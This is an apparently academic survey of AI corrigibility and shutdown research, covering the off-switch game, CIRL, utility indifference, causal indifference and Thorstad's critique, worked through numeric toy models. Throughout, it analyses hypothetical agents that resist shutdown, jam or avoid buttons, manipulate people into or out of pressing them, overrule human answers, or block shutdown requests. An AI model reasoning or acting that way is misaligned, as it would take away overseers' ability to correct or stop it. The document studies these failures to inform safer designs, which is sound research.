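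The result depends on the human's choice carrying information about whether the action is good. If lightning were as likely to switch the robot off before a good action as before a bad one, the robot would never do better by waiting than by taking the better of its other two options, acting immediately or switching itself off. The agents in Soares and colleagues' 2015 model assign a utility to a press of the off switch, whereas this robot treats the press as evidence that its plan was bad. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves the same guarantee for a version in which the human sends a message about their preferences and the robot uses it to estimate their utilities.

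Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged the limits. A car driving a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch, because the toddler is a worse judge of what to do than the car. In general, a robot that is certain of V will wait only for a perfectly rational human. More uncertainty makes a robot readier to wait, but too much makes it less useful, because it can no longer tell which actions are worth proposing. They also noted that a robot with another source of information might disable its switch, consult that source and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats this as a separate condition on deference, alongside well-calibrated beliefs.

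### Carey's sign error

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) looks at what happens if the programmers make a mistake. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, an AI system tries to maximise a human's reward while learning what that reward is. Carey's robot has a formula for the reward with one unknown, θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and only the human knows its value.

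The robot can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky route worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The human first tells it which to take. The robot treats this order as evidence about θ, but allows for a less than 1% chance that the human is choosing at random.

With probability 0.1, whatever the value of θ, the robot's formula has a sign error and gives the risky route a value of 2 + 52θ. The robot doesn't know that its formula might be wrong. It expects either 2 or 54 from the risky route, so no order can persuade it to take the safe option. In 5% of cases the formula is faulty and θ is 1, and the human loses 50. This takes 2.5 off the expected value of the game. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the total is negative whatever the human does. With the best possible orders, it is

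0.45 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05.

Carey then adds a shutdown button partway along the risky route. Obeying an order to shut down there would limit the loss to 0, but the faulty robot compares 0 with 2 or 54 and carries on, because its formula implies that the order must be a mistake. The human is therefore no better off than without the button.

Next, Carey hard-codes the robot to obey any shutdown order. The human can then ask for the safe option and order a shutdown if the robot takes the risky route anyway. A correct robot earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, so the expected value is 0.9. If the human instead uses the risky route when θ is 0, the expected value rises to 1.45. The improvement of 2.5 over −1.05 comes entirely from preventing the loss of 50.

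The hard-coding works only if the robot passes the button. If a detour leads to the same destination without passing it, the faulty robot takes the detour, because it sees a small chance that the human will order a shutdown by mistake. It never disobeys a shutdown order, because the human never gets a chance to give one, but the expected value is negative again.

A large reward for shutting down doesn't help, because a robot that gets 100 for it will go to the button and shut down whether it is faulty or correct. The human gets nothing from either robot, just as Quitter sorts few letters.

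The negative totals depend on Carey's choice of numbers. If the probability of a sign error is p, the best the human can expect without a working override is 1.5 − 25.5p, which is negative only when p is above about 5.9%. With a 1% chance of error, the game would be worth playing. But a robot with the faulty formula ignores the order however unlikely the fault was, and if the possible loss were large enough, even a very small p would make the game a losing one.

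### A cost or a gain of 0.01

Carey's last two games are almost identical. In both, the robot obeys shutdown orders and can take the detour. Its reward for shutting down equals what it would expect, once at the button, from continuing. This is a simple version of a proposal called utility indifference. The robot no longer loses anything by being shut down, so its choice of route depends only on how the detour itself affects its reward.

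If the detour costs 0.01, the faulty robot goes past the button and shuts down when told to. The human can again expect 0.9. If the detour earns 0.01, the faulty robot takes it and the loss of 50 returns. These are the results of all seven games:

| Game | What a faulty robot does when θ = 1 | Best the human can expect |
|---|---|---|
| No button | Takes the risky route | −1.05 |
| Button, robot decides whether to obey | Ignores the order | −1.05 |
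| Button, obedience hard-coded | Shuts down | 1.45 |
| As above, with a detour | Avoids the button | −1.05 |
| As above, with 100 for shutting down | Shuts down | 0 |
| Compensation for shutdown, detour costs 0.01 | Shuts down | At least 0.9 |
| Compensation for shutdown, detour earns 0.01 | Avoids the button | −1.05 |

These two games make a good case for paying attention to single failures. If a developer tests the robot only where the detour leaves it worse off, it will shut down every time, even when its formula is faulty, and more such tests would only add to its good record. Yet the robot would avoid the button as soon as doing so left it slightly better off, and the human would then expect a loss instead of a gain. The game where the detour benefits the robot is enough to refute the claim that compensated robots don't avoid their buttons.

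The same pair also shows that a small difference can separate a failure from a success. The failure depends on the detour being rewarded. Carey's only reason to expect this, given briefly, is that a robot might find another use for the button's materials or computing resources. Carey calls a reward just as realistic as a penalty but offers no evidence about how often either would occur. A designer who knew about the detour could remove the problem with a penalty of 0.02, but preventing all such failures would require knowing about every detour, including any that the robot discovers later.

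Adjusting the compensation until the robot is exactly indifferent between the two routes would leave its choice undefined. Carey considers having the robot defer to the human whenever it is indifferent. But the compensation makes it indifferent at every button, so it would always defer there, and giving it any autonomy would have little point.

### The premise that Carey drops

In the off-switch game, the robot may be unsure how much an action is worth, but it aims to maximise the value the human actually gets. Carey drops this premise. The faulty robot maximises a formula that is wrong for θ = 1, and learning more about θ will not correct the formula.

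*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proved a more general result about robots that infer what a human wants from the human's orders. If such a robot updates its beliefs correctly, it does at least as well on average as one that follows every order. Carey points out that a sign error makes the robot's beliefs wrong, so the theorem doesn't apply. Milli and colleagues had already shown that their robot won't follow even its first order if none of the preferences it considers possible would make that order the best one. Carey's faulty robot is in this position when the human tells it to shut down.

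Carey's robot is therefore not a counterexample to the theorem about the off-switch game, and Carey accepts that the theorem holds if the robot's formula and prior beliefs contain no errors. In a comment on Freedman and Gleave's post about the dispute, *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (2022), Gleave says that any method can fail if people implement it wrongly, and that as far as Gleave knows, the inventors of CIRL never believed it would ensure corrigibility under Carey's assumptions. Carey does refute a broader claim that is easy to read into the theorem, that a robot will accept shutdown as long as it is unsure what people want, because the faulty robot is unsure about θ and still does not accept shutdown.

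An obvious repair is to make the robot unsure about the formula too. Suppose the faulty robot gave the correct formula a 10% chance. Before hearing from the human, it would see a 5% chance that the risky route was worth −50. A shutdown order would make sense in that case and would otherwise be a rare mistake, so after the order the robot would raise that chance to about 94% and shut down.

Carey answers that a designer would have to do this for every error that could matter. Reasoning about all possible worlds and all possible values is intractable, so real systems will use approximations, which can contain errors too. Milli and colleagues, for example, proposed that a robot obey for a trial period, check how well it can predict the human's orders, and keep obeying if it predicts them badly. Carey describes a robot that mistakes two actions, one better than the other, for the same action.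 The human keeps choosing the better one, and the robot scores its predictions as perfect. When the trial ends, it takes the worse action every time, so if the better action is to shut down, the robot will never shut down again.

Carey's best argument is that people need a shutdown button when their other precautions have failed, perhaps because the system has a fault that its designers missed. A guarantee that holds only if there are no such faults is least likely to apply when someone has reason to press the button. Any method can fail if badly implemented, but methods can differ in how much must be implemented correctly. In the preprint of the same paper, Carey (2017) proposes a small shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that can override the rest of the system. The system should have no incentive to damage or evade the module, and a slight incentive to keep it, even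 if much of its other code is wrong. Carey thinks such a system could feasibly be described within CIRL but doesn't construct one.

### Neth and misleading answers

Neth supplies a second case in which the robot makes no mistake about its goal. Rob still wants what is best for Alice, but there is a small probability ε that the answer it receives doesn't match what she wants. The line might be noisy, or Alice might be lying, deceiving herself or answering strategically. If Rob asks and does as it is told, it loses a share ε of the benefit and suffers a share ε of the damage:

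(1 − ε)b − εd.

Booking without asking is still worth b − d, so asking is better only if

ε < d / (b + d).

When Rob was unsure about the hotel, b was 18 and d was 8, so it would ask as long as fewer than about 31% of answers were misleading. When it was confident, b was 40.5 and d was 0.5, and the limit fell to 1.2%. For any rate of misleading answers above zero, a sufficiently confident Rob will book without asking.

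Suppose that 2% of answers are misleading. For the confident Rob, asking and complying is then worth 39.68, while booking at once is worth 40. If Rob did ask and heard "no", it would still estimate about a 16% chance that Alice wanted the hotel. Alice would gain much more from a booking she wanted than she would lose from one she didn't, so Rob would still value booking at about 2.8 and would prefer to overrule her.

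This exposes a weakness in the reasoning behind the guarantee. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. According to the theorem, free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that maximises expected utility and is sure to update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Rob satisfies these conditions and doesn't object to hearing Alice's answer, but it does object to being bound by it. If Alice is reliable, hearing her answer and being bound by it lead to the same action, because Rob would always choose to do what she said.

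Neth also argues that some agents won't want to hear the answer. Agents that give extra weight to the worst outcomes may avoid information because it could mislead them, and agents that don't assign exact probabilities may avoid it too. An agent that thinks it might update its beliefs wrongly can also have reason to refuse free information. That possibility is hard to dismiss, because exact updating is computationally intractable in general and any physical machine can malfunction. All this makes it less likely that real systems will satisfy the guarantee's conditions, though Neth doesn't show how often such agents would refuse information.

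The 1.2% figure depends on the kind of mistake Alice makes. Neth assumes that she is equally likely to answer wrongly about a hotel she would love and one she barely cares about. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead model a human who errs mostly when little is at stake, with a probability of 1/(1 + e<sup>|V|/β</sup>), where a larger β means more mistakes. If Alice erred this way, the confident Rob would keep asking her as long as fewer than about 8% of her answers were wrong. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg et al., 2017) extends the analysis to other beliefs and other kinds of irrationality. Changing the kind of mistake moves the limit but doesn't remove it, since a robot that is certain the action is good gains nothing by asking someone who might wrongly say no.

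Rob may be right to ignore an unreliable Alice. Milli and colleagues argue that a car should not let a child switch it to manual driving by accident, and Neth agrees that Rob acts rationally by its own standards. But Rob's decision is only as good as its prior beliefs about Alice. The off-switch game was attractive because designers seemed not to have to specify exactly what people want. If Alice's answers can mislead Rob, designers have to get Rob's prior beliefs right instead, which is presumably just as hard. This is close to Carey's point, although Neth reaches it without assuming a fault in Rob's code.

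Neth concludes that anyone trying to prove that AI systems will defer faces a dilemma, because many real systems may not satisfy assumptions strong enough to support a proof, and weaker assumptions that cover more systems don't prove much. Neth allows that some set of assumptions in between might work. Even if robots nearly always deferred, Neth argues, a single exception could be irreversible, as in Russell's example of a robot that solves climate change in a way that turns the sky permanently orange. Neth adds that misleading signals seem too common for exceptions to be very rare. This is a plausible judgement, but Neth doesn't estimate how rare exceptions would be.

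### When the human knows less than the robot

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, present a failure with a rational human, a robot that shares the human's goal, and no misleading answers. The human wants to delete some files. Their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the human knows which. The robot has obtained some code, which is either legacy code for version 1.0 or modern code for version 2.0, and only the robot knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these values, and not running it is worth 0:

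| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always asks, the human doesn't know whether they are approving legacy or modern code. Their best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is 2. The expected payoff over all four cases is then 1. If the robot instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the expected payoff rises to 7/4. Under the best joint plan, the robot therefore bypasses the human half the time.

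Garber and colleagues prove that a robot can always defer without loss if its observations add nothing to what the human already knows. In the original game the human knows V, so this condition holds automatically and is easy to overlook. But a capable AI system may well see things that its overseers don't. The failure in the file game is therefore useful even to someone who defends the original theorem, because it identifies a condition that a designer would have to ensure. If the robot could tell the human which code it had, the human could make every decision and the expected value would rise to 2. Partial measures are less dependable. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the human more information, or allowing limited communication, can make the robot defer less.

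The robot that bypasses the human in this game is doing what is best for them. Its failure to defer is a counterexample to a guarantee of deference, but it causes no harm on average. Carey's faulty robot, by contrast, causes the human a loss of 50 when θ is 1. An example of a robot failing to defer therefore supports a claim about danger only with further argument.

Freedman and Gleave make this distinction in a game of many rounds. When the human tells the robot to shut down in response to one proposal, the robot learns that this proposal was bad, but it may have others worth making. It therefore does nothing for the rest of the round and proposes something else in the next, which violates the shutdown order. If the human can also say "wait", the robot can treat "shut down" as a sign that no other proposal is worth making, and it has no reason to stay on. Even without the "wait" option,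 the robot doesn't carry out the action the human rejected. Freedman and Gleave suggest that robots that fall short of strict corrigibility in this way might still avoid the worst outcomes, and that researchers should try to measure how far short they fall.

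## Whether many failed designs add up to a general obstacle

One failure can refute a guarantee, but it can't show that every design will fail. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI alignment, think a series of failures points to a general obstacle, though they have no theorem that all designs must fail. They proposed corrigibility as a research problem in 2014, and they and their collaborators then tried to describe a capable agent that lets people correct it. By their account, nobody found a good design.

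Much of MIRI's pessimism rests on this work. In 2025 two of its researchers, Yudkowsky and Soares, argued in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building superhuman AI with current methods would lead to human extinction. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (2025), a post on LessWrong, quotes a draft of the book's online supplement that describes the intuitions MIRI gained from these attempts as "the real reason" for its strong confidence that the problem is hard.

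### Swapping, combining and rescaling goals

*Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, a page of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recounts attempts to design an agent that accepts shutdown. It presents them as a conversation with a computer scientist who keeps proposing repairs. The agent has one utility function, U<sub>1</sub>, that rewards following the user's instructions and another, U<sub>2</sub>, that rewards shutting down with few side effects.

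The simplest design maximises U<sub>1</sub> and includes code that switches it to U<sub>2</sub> when someone presses a button. Until then, the agent judges outcomes by U<sub>1</sub>, and by that measure a press makes the future worse. An agent that learns about the button therefore has a reason to keep people away from it, and one that can edit its own code has a reason to delete the code that makes the switch.

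The computer scientist then combines the two functions into one, V, which equals U<sub>1</sub> if nobody has pressed the button and U<sub>2</sub> if somebody has. This removes the agent's reason to delete the code and gives it a reason to build successors that respond to the button, because a successor that ignored a press would score badly on V. But the agent now tries to cause a press if it expects more utility after one, and to prevent a press if it expects less.

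The next repair is to rescale the functions so that the agent expects the same utility in both cases. This works only until the agent's prospects change. Take the earlier example in which an uninterrupted run is worth 80, tampering costs 5, and the chance of a press is 50% under Leave, 10% under Prevent and 90% under Cause. If shutdown is also worth 80, the agent leaves the button alone. Now suppose that a motor burns out, so that an uninterrupted run is worth only 50, or 45 with tampering. The expected utilities become:

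- Leave: 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 50 = 65
- Prevent: 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 45 = 48.5
- Cause: 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 45 = 76.5

The agent now tries to get itself shut down. If its prospects had improved to 110 instead, it would have blocked the button, because blocking it would have had an expected value of 102.5, compared with 95 for leaving it alone.

### Utility indifference

A more careful version recalculates the compensation as the agent's prospects change. The idea comes from Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010), which imagines an AI wired to explosives and a person with a finger on the detonator. Such an AI would normally try to take control of the detonator, but it would have no reason to if it valued being blown up exactly as much as carrying on. Armstrong proved that one can adjust a utility function so that the probability of a chosen random event, such as the result of a quantum measurement,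 does not affect the agent's earlier decisions.

Soares and colleagues adapted this to a button that people press. Let U<sub>N</sub> be the utility function for normal work and U<sub>S</sub> the one for shutdown. After a press, the agent receives U<sub>S</sub> plus a correction that depends on its earlier action a:

f(a) = E[U<sub>N</sub> | no press, a] − E[U<sub>S</sub> | press, a].

The first term compensates the agent for the work it would have done, and the second cancels whatever it expects to get from shutting down. In the example with the motor, the compensation falls along with the value of continuing, so the agent has nothing to gain from a press. Soares and colleagues proved that this agent shuts down after a press, and that before a press it acts exactly like an agent that maximises U<sub>N</sub> and believes nobody will press the button. It therefore won't give up any value it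 expects from an uninterrupted run to make a press more or less likely.

This belief causes two problems. Suppose the agent is writing software for construction machinery. The project is worth 100 by U<sub>N</sub> without a stop function and 99 with one, because the function takes time to write. If someone presses the button, U<sub>S</sub> is −1,000 if the machinery keeps running and 0 if it stops. Without the stop function, the correction is 100 + 1,000 = 1,100, so the agent expects 100 whether or not anyone presses the button. With the stop function, it expects 99 either way. The agent therefore leaves the function out, and would do so however bad the runaway machinery was, because the correction would grow by the same amount as the penalty.

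The other problem arises when the agent can link the button to other events. In an example from the 2015 paper, U<sub>N</sub> is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that just watches the toss expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button when the coin lands tails, it expects 10. If the button isn't pressed, the coin must have landed heads, so the expected utility without a press is 10, and the correction raises the expected utility after a press to 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, although the arm doesn't affect the coin. An agent that couldn't reach its button might commit itself to frightening people after every setback so that they would shut it down. Armstrong's original proof avoids this problem because it assumes that the random event is independent of everything before it, which isn't true of a button that people press for a reason.

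Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia of alignment research, lists further attempts. One gives fixed weights to the cases where the shutdown button is and isn't pressed, say 25% and 75%, whatever the actual probabilities. The agent then gains nothing by changing the chance of a press, but it can buy a lottery ticket and commit to pressing the button if the ticket loses. The button then goes unpressed only if the ticket wins, and because that case always counts for 75%, the agent acts as if it had a 75% chance of winning. Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor proposed choosing an action that is best given the probability of a press that the action itself produces. In a simple version, there may be no such action, because each choice changes the probability in a way that makes a different choice best.

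### The step from failed designs to a general claim

MIRI's argument from these failures is roughly this. If there were a natural way for a capable AI to accept correction, people could hope to find a simple version of it in simple models. Mathematicians have looked and have found a new problem with each fix. So there is probably no such way, and the complications of real systems won't make the task easier.

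MIRI also offers an explanation for the pattern on another page of the supplement, *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*. It calls corrigibility "anti-natural" because solving hard problems requires finding ways around obstacles, and a programmer's restrictions are obstacles too.

The argument needs this explanation because a count of failures is weak evidence when the attempts resemble one another. Suppose that a simple working design exists and that each serious attempt has a 10% chance of finding it. Ten independent attempts would all fail about 35% of the time. After ten failures, someone who started at even odds would be about 74% confident that no such design exists. But if all ten attempts relied on the same idea and would succeed or fail together, they would count as one attempt, and the person would be only about 53% confident.

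MIRI's attempts are closer to the second case. Nearly all of them take an agent that maximises expected utility and look for a better way to combine two utility functions. Soares and colleagues dismissed some alternatives on informal grounds. For instance, they rejected penalties for deception because the agent would look for forms of deception that the definition didn't cover. They wrote that if a toaster design is going to burn the bread, the next step isn't to add a refrigerating element. That is a sensible engineering principle, but it doesn't show that every design with penalties fails.

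They also suggested that a solution might mean abandoning utility maximisation, and several later proposals differ from MIRI's designs in basic ways. Thornley proposes agents with incomplete preferences. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson accept the incentive to cause shutdown that MIRI's designs were meant to remove. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* treats shutdown as a game in which the AI assists a human and can also defer to them, an option the standard set-up lacks. The failures of combined utility functions are little evidence about whether any of these proposals would work.

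The search was also small. MIRI held workshops with mathematicians, including a gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad, but its researchers admit in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that this did not exhaust the possibilities. They say the world has put far less effort into the problem than into string theory, and that nobody offers salaries for it that match those for making AI more capable. Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, proposes training an AI with corrigibility as its only goal. He told Robert Wiblin in an October 2025 interview that essentially no empirical work had followed, not even a benchmark or a training run.

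It is also unclear whether difficulties in these models carry over to trained systems. MIRI's researchers don't expect real AIs to have utility functions that programmers can set. They compare their puzzle to a physics exercise about a perfect sphere on a frictionless slope, and argue that anyone who can't solve it will have even more trouble with a real slope. A commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* objects that the problem may be so hard because the models strictly separate beliefs from goals and assume the axioms from which expected utility follows. Another replies that expected utility is still the best theory available, and that its predictions, like those of Newton's theory, shouldn't be discarded just because the theory is imperfect. Others answer that physicists know where Newton's theory fails, but nobody has a comparable rule for where expected utility fails, and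 that both animals and language models routinely depart from expected utility.

Arbital describes one result that supports the objection. Orseau and Armstrong studied whether agents that people can interrupt for a few steps would learn to avoid the interruptions. They found that agents trained by Q-learning, a standard method of training by reward, would not. A Q-learner estimates the value of a situation from the best situation it could reach next, so interruptions don't lower its estimates. It is easier to interrupt because it ignores the interruptions, which an ideal utility maximiser would take into account. Orseau and Armstrong's agents can't modify themselves, so this doesn't solve MIRI's problem, but it is a counterexample to the idea that moving from an ideal agent to a real learning method can only make matters worse.

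### What the 2015 paper proved

Holtman and Thornley describe the 2015 paper's results differently. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2020), Holtman, an independent researcher, reads it as proving that the designs it considered fail the fourth desideratum, which concerns subagents and successors. Thornley takes it to show, roughly, that expected utility maximisers "often" have a reason to tamper with the shutdown button.

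The paper supports the narrower reading. Its first two theorems concern the combined function with a fixed utility for shutdown, and show that the agent will give up utility to prevent a button press if that fixed utility is too low and to cause one if it is too high. They don't rule out a safe range in between, like the one from 68.75 to 81.25 in the earlier example. The other four theorems concern the indifferent agent, and only the last, about subagents, describes a failure. The only general claim Soares and colleagues make about designs is that "it seems possible" that no simple combination of the two functions meets all their desiderata.

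Thornley's summary is a fair rough account of what the theorems suggest, because a designer who has to fix the utility of shutdown in advance could easily miss the safe range. But "often" is a judgement about how likely that is, and no theorem in the paper establishes it. The indifferent agent is also an expected utility maximiser, and it won't give anything up to change the chance of a press in the way the first two theorems describe. Holtman's summary is slightly too narrow because it omits those two theorems and the coin example.

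One argument in the paper does apply to every design. The fifth desideratum requires the agent to maximise U<sub>N</sub> unless someone presses the button. Read strictly, this means that before a press the agent must act exactly as a U<sub>N</sub>-maximiser would. Such an agent would not give up any U<sub>N</sub> for a stop function, but the fourth desideratum requires it to build only machinery that obeys shutdown commands. No agent can satisfy strict readings of both desiderata when building obedient machinery yields less U<sub>N</sub>.

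This is a real obstacle, but a designer can get past it by letting the agent do slightly less of its normal work to stay correctable. Thorstad argues, however, that existing technical solutions have a high "safety tax", meaning that they considerably reduce performance. A large loss of performance would be a serious problem for developers, but it wouldn't show that corrigible agents are impossible.

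### Holtman's safety layer

Holtman claims to have built an agent that meets all five desiderata and a sixth that Holtman added. The running example is an AI in charge of a car factory. It earns 2 for each petrol car built before people press a button to stop petrol car production, and −2 for each one built after. Electric cars always earn 1. At each time step, the agent can build ten cars of either kind, or build nine petrol cars and use the remaining capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press.

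Without the safety layer, the agent lobbies to delay the button press even when one round of lobbying moves it by only a tenth of a time step. Holtman then varied the reward for electric cars after the press. The agent lobbied to delay the press at 1.5, lobbied to bring it forward at 2.5, and didn't lobby at exactly 2, which is the narrow balance that Soares and colleagues described. The safety layer has the agent calculate the balancing amount at the moment of the press, so the designers don't need to know it in advance. According to Holtman's proofs, an agent with this layer also has an incentive to protect the layer's key parts.

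The proofs cover a large set of "non-hostile" universes, but not those with forces strong enough to break the safety features. The simulated agent predicts its universe perfectly and has nothing to learn. The fourth and fifth desiderata strictly conflict here too, so Holtman's formal versions must either relax one of them or exclude cases in which obedient subagents require more resources. Holtman also reports that a later paper describes an agent that satisfies every desideratum but is still less corrigible than its designers would want.

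### Causal indifference

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, analyse a different repair, which Jessica Taylor described in 2016. Causal indifference has the agent choose the plan with the highest value of

E[U<sub>N</sub> | do(no press)] + E[U<sub>S</sub> | do(press)].

The term "do" means that the agent evaluates each case as if someone outside the model had set the button, so nothing that it does can affect whether a press occurs. It also can't treat the absence of a press as evidence that the coin landed heads. If U<sub>S</sub> is 0 whenever everything stops, the two earlier examples come out as follows:

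| Plan | Value under utility indifference | Value under causal indifference |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery with a stop function | 99 | 99 + 0 = 99 |
| Machinery without one | 100 | 100 − 1,000 = −900 |
| Watch the coin | 5 | 5 |
| Build the arm | 10 | 5 |

The causally indifferent agent writes the stop function because it gives weight to the case in which someone presses the button. In doing so, it violates the strict version of the fifth desideratum. It gains nothing from the arm because setting the button from outside does not change the chance that the coin lands tails.

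Carey and Everitt measure such designs against a property they call shutdown instructability, which has three parts:

- The agent is obedient, which means that it and any subagents shut down whenever the human asks.
- It ensures that the human is vigilant, which means that they ask for a shutdown whenever, given what they know, it would be better than letting the agent continue.
- It is cautious, which means that the human can expect to be no worse off than a neutral baseline if the agent shuts down.

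They prove that an agent with all three parts leaves the human no worse off than the baseline on average. They also prove that causal indifference produces such an agent if the penalty for failing to shut down is large enough, an obedient plan exists, and the plans that score best already ensure vigilance and caution. The last condition assumes a large part of what a designer would want to prove. An agent with no interest in influencing the human's decision also has no reason to inform the human, so it may not report a fault that it notices but the human can't see. The human then has no reason to press the button.

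Carey and Everitt give an example in which causal indifference fails to solve the problem. They propose another algorithm, which maximises reward among the plans that have all three parts and will find such a plan if one exists. But vigilance and caution depend on what the human values, and as Carey and Everitt acknowledge, a designer who could specify those values could instead build an agent to pursue them.

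### Are the constructions too narrow?

Both constructions satisfy formal properties that are narrower than corrigibility in the ordinary sense. The models treat a button press as a labelled event, but a real system would have to distinguish a person pressing the button from an object falling on it. Shutdown instructability also permits some manipulation. Carey and Everitt describe an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant human need not shut it down, because its overall effect is good, but the 2015 definition of corrigibility forbids such manipulation.

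The same complaint also weakens MIRI's argument, because MIRI's designs failed in models with the same kind of labelled button. If these models leave out too much for a success to be informative, the failures are less informative too. MIRI could reply that failing an easy test is stronger evidence than passing one. This reply would work if the models were always easier than reality, but the Q-learning result gives some reason to doubt that they are.

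## The case that neither kind of result shows much as it stands

An obvious objection to the claim that AI could cause a catastrophe is that we could switch off a system that was about to cause one. Researchers answer this objection with theorems and observed failures. Thorstad argues that neither is enough to answer it, even if every proof is valid and every failure is real.

The answer works only if a narrower version of the shutdown problem is hard, that of designing a competent agent that shuts down on request and doesn't try to prevent requests when its actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. Such a catastrophe would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently destroy most of its potential. Neither Thornley's theorems nor an observed failure implies that an agent would resist shutdown when carrying on would be catastrophic and someone had asked it to stop.

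People often try to close this gap by pointing out that staying switched on helps with almost any goal. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) replies that an agent can find something useful for its goals without being willing to do anything to get it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many things, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank, even if sure of getting away with it, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. An agent that places some value on human survival might likewise find staying on useful but not want to stay on if that meant a catastrophe.

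### Preferences before and after a request

Thorstad's main example is a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would prefer to eat it, but drops it when Thorstad tells it to. Its preference before the order is a poor guide to its preference afterwards. Similarly, an agent may prefer to keep running until somebody asks it to shut down, and then prefer to shut down.

Thorstad takes the First Theorem to describe only the agent's preferences before a request to stop, but it also covers preferences after one. Thornley's trajectories include past states, so if someone has already asked the agent to stop, both U (no press) and P (a press) include the request. The theorem then applies to whatever preference the agent has between them.

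But the theorem doesn't establish which of the two the agent prefers. The usual reason for thinking it prefers U is that it can achieve more while running, and this reason does assume that nobody has objected. Thorstad's distinction is a good criticism of that assumption.

### What a request can change

Thornley's decision tree starts with the agent's choice between Leave, Prevent and Cause. Thorstad adds an earlier step in which a human either asks the agent to shut down or doesn't. The agent then updates its beliefs before choosing, which can change the outcome.

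The first is through the agent's beliefs. A request to stop is a sign that something may go badly wrong if the agent carries on. Suppose the letter-sorting machine can sort 40 letters by noon or 80 by evening, and loses nothing by tampering with its button. It counts a fire in the office as a loss of 10,000 letters. On an ordinary day, there is a 0.01% chance that running past noon will start a fire. This lowers the expected value of the long shift from 80 letters to 79, so the machine still prefers it to the short shift, which is worth 40.

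Now suppose the supervisor asks the machine to stop on 90% of the days when a fire is coming and on 1% of other days. After a request, the chance of a fire rises to about 0.89%. The long shift is now worth about 80 − 89 = −9, so the machine prefers to stop at noon. It still satisfies all six conditions of the First Theorem, so the theorem implies that it will choose Cause. Thornley would count this as a failure, but Thorstad, who allows agents to cause their own shutdown, would not.

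The example also shows how this could go wrong. If the supervisor asked on 5% of ordinary days instead of 1%, a request would raise the chance of a fire to only 0.18%, and the machine would want to carry on. Thorstad suggests letting people express how strongly they are concerned, which would help to separate emergencies from routine requests. The machine must also care enough about fires. Thorstad names two ways in which an agent might not:

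- **Catastrophic underweighting** means that the agent assigns much less disvalue to a disaster than it should. If the machine counted a fire as a loss of only 1,000 letters, the request would take about 9 letters off the long shift, and it would carry on.
- **Rapid swamping** means that the agent values something else so much that an achievable amount of it outweighs the disaster. If the machine could sort 1,000 letters in the afternoon instead of 40, it would accept the extra risk of a 10,000-letter loss.

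Both are much worse than ordinary misalignment. In Thorstad's example, an agent that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned, but it would be very unlikely to let humanity die for tea. Thorstad argues that anyone who uses the theorem as evidence of catastrophic risk must state and defend an assumption roughly this strong.

The reasoning about beliefs comes from the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues and has the same weaknesses. Neth showed that an agent may still have reason to bypass the human if the human sometimes answers wrongly, and Garber and colleagues showed the same for a human who knows less than the agent.

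The request can also change the trajectories that the agent compares. An agent that is indifferent to having touched a button may still mind having defied an order. If it cares about respecting people's wishes, it will not value two trajectories equally when both begin with a request and they differ only in whether the agent then chose Prevent or Cause. Such an agent violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, the third condition of the First Theorem. Thorstad's argument casts doubt on only this one of Thornley's six conditions.

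Violating the condition isn't enough to make an agent safe, though, because the agent must dislike defiance more than it gains from it. Suppose that the sorting machine ignores fires, and that a request raises the chance of a press under Leave from 50% to 80%. Jamming the button lowers the chance to 10% in either case. The expected numbers of letters are:

| | Leave | Prevent | Gain from Prevent |
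|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 60 | 76 | 16 |
| Request | 48 | 76 | 28 |

The request makes jamming the button more attractive, because the machine now expects the button to be pressed if it does nothing. It will leave the button alone only if it counts defiance as a loss of more than 28 letters. If it could sort 1,000 letters in the afternoon, it would have to count defiance as a loss of more than 700.

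### Preventing the request

Thorstad also requires that the agent doesn't try to prevent requests. The enlarged tree doesn't test this, because the human decides whether to make a request before the agent does anything. If the agent can act earlier, the problem with MIRI's goal-switching design comes back, because an agent that will obey any request it hears may have a reason to make sure it never hears one.

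Whether an agent tries to block requests depends on why it obeys them. The machine that worries about fires has no reason to block the supervisor's requests, because they give it useful information. It expects to gain about half a letter a day by hearing them and acting on them. If the supervisor asks the machine that only dislikes defiance to stop, it will leave the button alone and can expect 48 letters. If the supervisor never asks, it can jam the button without defying anyone and expect 76. It would therefore give up as many as 28 letters to keep the supervisor from asking, unless it also disliked preventing people from telling it what they want.

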